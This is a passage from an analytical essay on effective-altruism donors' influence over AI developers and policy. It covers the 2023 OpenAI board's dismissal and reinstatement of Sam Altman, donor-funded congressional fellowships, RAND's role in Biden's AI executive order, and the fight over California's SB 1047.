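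Donors may still have influenced Anthropic before it was founded, by paying for the forums, courses and career advice that brought people into AI safety. A researcher could investigate this by asking Anthropic's first 40 employees how they entered the field and what they would have done otherwise. If many came through donor-funded programmes and would have chosen other careers without them, the donors' influence would be large, even though they could not have told any of the employees what to do. This influence would not be undue in the sense used here, because the donors supported the programmes openly and the employees made their own choices.

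## November 2023: the OpenAI board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism or its donors. By 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and both women were leaving the board. This is the best available test of whether people with ties to the movement controlled an AI developer, because Toner and McCauley held votes and used them. Anthropic's early backers never had to find out whether they could overrule its founders. Most of the people involved in Altman's dismissal later had to explain themselves under oath because of Musk's lawsuit.

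### Six directors

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so the board chose its own members. It had nine at the start of 2023 and shrank to six within months, after the departures of Shivon Zilis, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded a rival AI company.

| Director | Route to the board | Tie to EA or its donors | Vote to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder | Had wanted Moskovitz to help govern OpenAI in 2015 | Excluded |
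| Greg Brockman | Co-founder | None known | Excluded |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder | None known | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Joined in April 2018 while running Quora | Sat on the board of Asana, the software company Moskovitz ran | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur, joined in November 2018 | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Joined in September 2021, perhaps on Karnofsky's recommendation | Had worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded her Georgetown centre | Yes |

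Open Philanthropy had not held a board seat since Karnofsky resigned two years earlier. He was a director when McCauley joined, so he probably had a say in her appointment. But neither she nor Toner represented Open Philanthropy on the board.

Toner and McCauley also could not have dismissed anyone by themselves, because a majority of the six-member board was four. If D'Angelo's seat at Asana counts as a tie to Moskovitz, that makes three votes. The fourth came from Sutskever, who had no known link to the movement and held about $4 billion of OpenAI's shares. Toner testified that he also started the discussions, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

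### The complaints about Altman

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), he says he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which was the case after the departures of 2023. One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots, and he produced a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

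Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes McCauley agreeing under questioning that six matters had counted against Altman. He had delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board. He had told the directors, wrongly, that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India without a safety review, and he had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release. He had claimed that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no safety review. He had also quoted McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board, but McCauley denied saying this.

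Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". The directors learned about OpenAI's start-up investment fund almost by accident, after D'Angelo heard people at a dinner asking about its structure and emailed the board. From the replies, they discovered that Altman owned the fund, although he had been serving as an independent director, supposedly with no financial interest in OpenAI.

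Altman had also tried to remove D'Angelo. In April 2023 he told the board that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest because Quora sold a chatbot product that used several companies' models. The directors had already agreed to disqualify only people closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora trained none. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

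The memo was weaker than its length suggests, because most or all of its screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked her stories with the other people in them, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati later backed up one of the central claims under oath. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports her testimony that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Her testimony calls for some caution, because by then she ran a competing AI company. Sutskever ran one too, but he still owned OpenAI shares and stood to lose money by damaging OpenAI.

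### Five days

On Friday 17 November OpenAI announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman lost his board seat. The directors had not let Altman or Brockman answer the complaints and had not consulted Microsoft. They gave the public no examples, so employees and investors had little information beyond that sentence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he got no details either and considered the board's handling "amateur city" (Lopatto, 2026).

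After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives met the directors and told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and her wording was even blunter.

That weekend, probably on Saturday, the board also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very soon after they began. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner said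 only, in testimony, that appointing Dario Amodei as OpenAI's chief executive had been "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

On Sunday night, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Murati had privately supported the dismissal while also talking to Altman about his return. Toner later said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", a remark quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

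Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, as chair and Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary. The other three directors who had voted against Altman left.

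### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or official overturned their decision. But they couldn't make anyone else stay, and Microsoft was ready to hire the people who left.

Employees had a lot of money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing hiring them, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying staff for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Divided evenly among 750 people, $25 billion is about $33 million each, more than Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. The real holdings were surely much less even, but almost all employees must have cared whether the company survived.

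Some employees had reasons besides money for wanting Altman back. One was Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for advanced AI. According to a press report reposted by Sarkari Forms, she feared that her colleagues would end up at Microsoft if he did not return, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Murati objected that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever, who had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

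Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied the computing power for its models. According to a court filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, the companies' 2023 agreement gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of AGI and 49% of the profits. The nonprofit whose directors controlled OpenAI would get 2% until outside investors had received their full returns, which the filing valued at $261 billion. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft could have carried on with OpenAI's models and most of its researchers.

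Nadella reassured customers by saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later explained that "below" meant computing power and "above" meant Microsoft's own AI products. Zilis took the phrase to mean complete control and found it terrifying, but she overstated Microsoft's position. Microsoft could make Altman's dismissal unworkable, but it could not fill the new board with its own candidates. Of the 14 people it suggested, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann ever joined, some months later.

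Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2017 that a board seat would give it a say over how OpenAI developed AI. Four directors agreed to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive in less than a week. This suggests that a board seat gave less influence than it appeared to.

### The case that effective altruism was behind it

At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy laid out much of the case for an EA motive in her questions. She asked about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's link to Karnofsky, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, and the Amodeis' positions at Anthropic. She also brought up an article Toner had published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he had supported removing Toner over it.

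Eddy's questions suggested that Toner was loyal to a group of people who had gone on to run a competitor. The merger talks and Toner's remark about letting OpenAI be destroyed are consistent with that suspicion. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so a merger might also have given him an indirect stake in OpenAI.

The months of argument over new directors are better evidence of an effort to shape the board. According to Heath, OpenAI considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Cotra worked there, so her appointment would have put one of its employees back on the board. Toner testified that Altman mostly proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock. Both sides plainly understood that the next director might decide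 who won a future dispute. But the safety researchers' supporters proposed them openly, in discussions that included Altman, and none of the four joined the board.

The evidence from the weekend itself is more ambiguous. OpenAI's charter gave it a primary duty to humanity, so a director could reasonably think that the mission might one day require destroying the company. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, though his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. The charter also promised to help a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI. That promise didn't apply, since nobody seems to have thought Anthropic was that close, but in 2018 OpenAI itself had endorsed the idea of joining forces with such a rival.

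The timing also makes it less likely that there was a plan to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. Sutskever, who had discussed Altman's removal with the other directors beforehand, said the proposal reached the board after the dismissal, and the talks failed over obstacles that a prepared plan would have dealt with. The directors seem more likely to have considered the proposal only once they realised they might lose the company.

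Nobody has produced a message in which Moskovitz, Karnofsky or anyone at Open Philanthropy told a director how to vote. OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to look for one, and the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial. A private conversation might have left no record, but the directors' own complaints are enough to explain why they acted, and two of the four who voted had never worked for an EA organisation.

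### The WilmerHale review and the trial

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had given its real reasons, and that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust. It found that worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances had not prompted the decision. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had hurried and made no full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

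If WilmerHale was right, the directors did not dismiss Altman to slow AI down, the motive that the ideological explanation usually assumes. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to tell customers that nobody had doubted its products' safety. McCauley also questioned whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board and she recalled Taylor mentioning his many connections to Altman. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. The finding did little to help Altman, who would have looked better if his opponents had acted from ideology rather than because they no longer believed him.

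Four of the six matters McCauley listed concern safety reviews or safety expertise, which seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding. The two accounts are compatible if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews and did not think the models themselves were dangerous. Toner and McCauley's statement after WilmerHale's investigation supports this interpretation. *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes them as saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

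The trial added sworn testimony, but no court has decided whether Altman misled his board. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), nine advisory jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their verdict. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Musk's lawyers selected parts of the recorded depositions to make Altman look dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers selected parts to make the directors look careless.

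### Whether a failed attempt still counts

A critic can accept that the board lost and still object to its attempt at control. For a few days, two people from a small movement were among the four directors deciding who would lead the best-known AI company, and they were willing to discuss putting it under the leadership of a rival with close ties to the same movement. They might have succeeded if Microsoft had been less determined or the staff less united.

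This objection has some force, because without Toner and McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo would have had two votes. If two of the start-up executives Altman preferred had held those seats, the board would probably have left him in place. And if Karnofsky did choose Toner as his successor, as Loeber suspects, Open Philanthropy's seat had its largest known effect two years after Open Philanthropy gave it up. His choice of director would then have changed the outcome without any instruction to her about what to do.

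The critic still has to explain what was undue about the dismissal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's main responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that his opinions about OpenAI assumed Musk's lawyers could prove the facts they alleged. But the general rule is not in dispute, and WilmerHale agreed that the directors had acted within their powers. Toner and McCauley openly held voting seats on the board, and Altman had served with both for two years and knew their views.

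The Anthropic talks are harder to defend. Toner had worked for an organisation whose co-founder was married to Anthropic's president, and she had just published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic at OpenAI's expense. No one has shown that she stood to gain from a merger, but the board should still have asked someone without those connections to judge the proposal, or at least recorded why it thought that unnecessary.

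None of this was regulatory capture, though the outcome resembled a private version of it. Altman's staff and OpenAI's largest investor forced out most of the directors who had tried to hold him to account, and Altman had previously suggested one of the new directors. The comparison is imperfect because D'Angelo stayed and the new board commissioned an outside investigation before it let Altman rejoin the board in March 2024.

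Campbell told the jury she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI broke up her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and she left. People who shared her concerns thought too little EA-linked influence remained at OpenAI.

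## 2023 and 2024: donor-funded policy work in Washington and California

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank that had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy, had helped the White House write President Biden's executive order on AI. Congress and the White House make binding rules, so critics could now allege regulatory capture in the strict sense. A 2024 California bill is the best test of that charge, because a donor-funded group sponsored it and the big developers had to decide whether to support it.

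### The Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy ran the fellowships itself at first. In 2021 it invited applications from people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. It offered them training, help in finding a post and full pay while they worked in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Fellows in Congress could expect to prepare hearings, brief members and draft legislation. The 2022 group of 15 cost $2.87 million, including training and grants to some of the hosts, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page. Ten fellows went to think tanks and similar groups, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

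Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch Helen Toner's research centre at Georgetown, ran the programme and then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he describes about ten weeks of part-time training followed by a one- or two-year placement. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far less than AI companies pay.

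Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists where they worked. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the Senate and House committees that handle technology and for the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

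The programme kept growing. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving and recommends Horizon, counts more than 50 placements and reports that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Republican offices have taken nine fellows and Democratic offices six, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

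Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. One fellow had worked on auditing AI tools for fairness and another had helped run the government's free Covid test programme. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) tells applicants that Horizon pays them and that the host supervises and directs everything they do.

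This is a good answer to the suspicion that donors give fellows orders, but a weaker one to the concern about selection. Open Philanthropy didn't need to instruct anyone if it chose people who already cared about the long-term effects of AI. A senator who gets a free specialist will hear more about whatever that specialist has spent years studying, which is close to what James Kwak meant by cultural capture. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

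Horizon also depends less on Open Philanthropy's donors than it did at first, though how much less is unclear. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors they don't have to name. Horizon's named supporters include the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative technology investor.

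The fellows' work overlaps most clearly with a donor's interest on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported these controls and another who studied them at the agency that enforces them. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. His office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Such rules suit American AI developers, including Anthropic, which has campaigned for them, but they reduce chipmakers' sales. Many members of both parties wanted the controls for military reasons, so a fellow's support may have changed little.

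### What the law allows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government and keep paying them. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars people on loan to an agency from working on specific matters that would affect their outside employer's finances. This restriction does not cover broad policy, and an AI rule would rarely affect the finances of a grant-funded nonprofit anyway.

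The Senate requires anyone who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days a year on outside pay to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. Under House ethics guidance, a fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's own knowledge. Whether Horizon fellows meet that standard depends on whether a safety law counts as a benefit to a donor who wants one. The guidance seems to be aimed at money and favours, and ethics officials have allowed scientific societies to place fellows in Congress for decades.

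Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers the practice improper even if it is legal. He told reporters that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write the rules for its own field, and called this a conflict of interest. His description fits the former OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office reasonably well, but not a biosecurity researcher paid by a foundation.

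Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, formally took up the accusation in July 2024. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reports that he wrote to several agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, to ask which employees had arrived under the 1970 act. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he complains that agencies need not report such staff loans to the government's central personnel office. His complaint is fair, because voters need to know about these arrangements to judge them.

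Cruz then claimed that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". His main evidence was a newspaper report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, so he had an interest to disclose, but he did not speak for the companies that dominated the market. Cruz had also made one of the best arguments for the fellowships when he said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, a remark that Founders Pledge quotes.

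Donors outside effective altruism had used this arrangement before. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

The label "donor-funded" can also mislead. Open Philanthropy's money helped to build Benjamin Buchanan's career, but taxpayers paid for his time in government. In 2021 and 2022 Jason Matheny, then a White House official, used the 1970 act to recruit Buchanan from Matheny's old research centre at Georgetown, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became a leading architect of the chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying his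 salary but the government repaid it every month, according to documents released in April 2026. Buchanan said he had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

### RAND and the executive order

Matheny took over RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He used the first gift to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), the second also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Open Philanthropy explained on its page about the April gift that it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work in government and at Georgetown.

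Few donors leave so much to one person's judgement. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both gifts, was then a director of Anthropic, and by October Matheny was one of the five trustees who would choose future Anthropic directors. In the same month that the think tank was advising the White House on rules for Anthropic, Muehlhauser recommended $10.5 million for it to spend as Matheny saw fit. Neither man was known to gain personally, and Matheny left the Trust that December, but this was a closer conflict of interest than most of those Cruz complained about.

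The order Biden signed on 30 October 2023 gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Politico reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, and several colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for this section. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee shortly before.

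RAND acknowledged making initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday, quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), said that RAND exists to research important topics and share that research. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order. But a few days before Biden signed it, Matheny had told RAND staff that their analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the next week. The statements are compatible if Matheny was speaking of his employees' work, though RAND took credit more readily in private than in public.

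Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, objected to the "conspiratorial tone" of Politico's article. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, he said that his team had not known about the order in advance, and that the order's provisions on protecting model weights came from promises the companies had made to the White House months earlier. He was not surprised that so many experts had ties to effective altruism because, he said, few others had worked on the subject until recently.

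RAND could do without the money more easily than Horizon could, because it earns well over $300 million a year, mostly from government contracts. The institution would have survived without Good Ventures, but its new AI programmes might not have existed. Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, nearly four-fifths of all the grants to RAND since 2020 listed in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*. Some of this was unrelated to AI, including a $14 million gift from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity. Good Ventures gave another $2.5 million in May 2025, after the controversy, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

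Cruz argued that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" by burdening newcomers. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after Matheny had left that role. The order's design also counts against his theory. When Biden signed it, no developer had publicly disclosed a training run that reached the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, so the reporting duty would fall first on the richest companies, and a start-up with a small model could ignore it. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. RAND and its funder almost certainly influenced the policy, but that does not mean the industry used them to obtain it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

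### Altman's licence and the accusation of fearmongering

Altman's Senate testimony is the best evidence that large developers wanted protective rules. On 16 May 2023 he told a subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency. Two weeks later Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy, organised the statement.

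In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", that borrowed Bruce Yandle's terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" for people who support regulation on principle and people who support it for profit. Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a cartel of AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source software. He thought some of the Baptists also had a financial interest, because people paid them to predict doom.

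Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused the companies more directly that October. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that some large technology firms were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source software. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and warned that they would leave a few companies in control of AI. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) covered the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit Ng's theory.

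All three accusers had interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm and Ng's fund invested in start-ups and LeCun's employer gave its models away. Their argument could still be right, but Ng's version gets the order of events wrong. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace organised work on extinction from AI to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that took up the problem in 2005. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. The fear was older than the companies and helped to create some of them, so they can't have invented it to protect their products.

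They could still have exploited it. Blumenthal announced a licensing plan in September 2023, four months after Altman had recommended one to his subcommittee. But OpenAI's conduct in Europe did not match its testimony. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. A company can sincerely want one kind of rule and dislike another, but it also loses nothing by calling for a licence that Congress may never create. Developers soon had an actual bill to support or oppose in California.

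### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who adapted such a model became responsible for the new version if the work cost more than $10 million and used enough computing power. The first draft had no cost threshold and also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, which alarmed start-ups because training gets cheaper every year.

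Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and could not retaliate against whistleblowers. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

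Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft it and campaigned for it. Only the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had close ties to EA donors. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023, and FTX had given it $6.5 million before collapsing. Encode Justice, a youth group with support from Omidyar Network, had started as a campaign against using algorithms to decide who gets bail. Economic Security California Action belonged to a network that Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, had helped set up to promote guaranteed incomes. Given the other two sponsors, it is hard to treat the bill as purely an EA project, although the Center for AI Safety's concerns clearly shaped the bill's definition of harm.

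The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tested AI models for safety and might have sold its services to developers the bill covered. After critics publicised this in July 2024, he gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists fighting the bill to give up theirs. He also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### How the developers responded

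In August Wiener weakened the bill. He dropped a proposed state agency for advanced AI and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. In most cases, the attorney general could seek fines only if harm had happened or was imminent.

| Developer | Before the August amendments | After them |
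|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No public position | Opposed the bill, preferring federal rules |
| Google | Objected | Still opposed |
| Meta | Objected, citing harm to open-source AI | Still opposed |
| Anthropic | Would support it only with amendments | Thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| xAI | No public position | Musk said that California should probably pass it |

OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, which suggests that donors and developers were not pursuing the same interest. The bill exempted small companies and was hardest on firms that release their weights, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. It would therefore have given large companies the advantage over open-source rivals that Ng had accused them of wanting. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing requirement 15 months earlier, yet the company fought a law that did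 not include one. Wiener observed that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill.

A defender of Ng and Andreessen could reply that OpenAI wanted federal protection, because it could then hope for one friendly regulator and freedom from state lawsuits. OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules fits this theory, but it also fits an ordinary wish to avoid regulation, since Congress showed no sign of passing a comparable law. The theory would be more convincing if OpenAI had put the same effort into a federal bill with duties as strict as California's.

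In July Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the bill's new agency and most of its provisions for enforcement before harm had occurred, and he largely did both. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this. Anthropic, the developer with the closest ties to effective altruism, was the most favourable of the four main developers, but it never endorsed the original bill and its support for the final one was lukewarm.

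This suggests that neither side controlled the other. If Anthropic had taken orders from EA donors, it would have backed the version of the bill that their grantee helped write. The donors' groups probably would not have spent six months promoting a bill that Anthropic wanted to change if they had been working for the company. The two sides bargained in public as separate organisations with overlapping beliefs.

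Anthropic may also have expected a commercial advantage. It had already published a safety policy and tested its models for dangerous abilities, so the law would have required fairly little new work from it. But the fixed cost of audits and paperwork would have taken a bigger share of Anthropic's revenue than of Google's or Meta's. The bill's cost threshold also exempted small start-ups, which a company trying to block new competitors would most want to burden.

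The changes Anthropic won look more like capture than its support does. A company in the industry asked for weaker enforcement and got it, which resembles what Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. But a critic would have to show that the weaker version served the public worse. Wiener also had to get the bill through the legislature against opposition from most of the technology industry, several members of Congress and well-known academics.

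The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even though a small model used in a dangerous setting might be a greater threat. The veto gave OpenAI, Google and Meta what they had asked for, but this doesn't prove that they caused it, since Newsom gave a reasonable public argument and had his state's economy to consider. Still, if anyone captured policy here, it is more likely to have been the companies that opposed the bill than the donors whose grantee had sponsored it.

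### Whether long-term risks crowded out present harms

Many of Open Philanthropy's critics cared less about who gained than about what officials were neglecting. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* summarises their complaint that attention to human extinction came at the expense of bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Politico's sources feared that Congress would put off rules on harms that people were already suffering. On this view, donors could help technology companies without meaning to, because a debate about future AI draws attention away from regulating current products.

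AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more moderate case. The group, which studies the effects of automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need governing. Someone can accept this objection about priorities without believing the donors are insincere.

The policies of these two years show little sign that extreme risks crowded out other AI issues, though some crowding out is plausible because officials' time is limited. Biden's order had whole sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. Only one of the nine AI forums that Schumer held for senators in late 2023 was mainly about extreme risks, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 other AI bills, including measures against election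 deepfakes. A California bill on discrimination by automated hiring tools failed in August 2024, but business groups had fought it.

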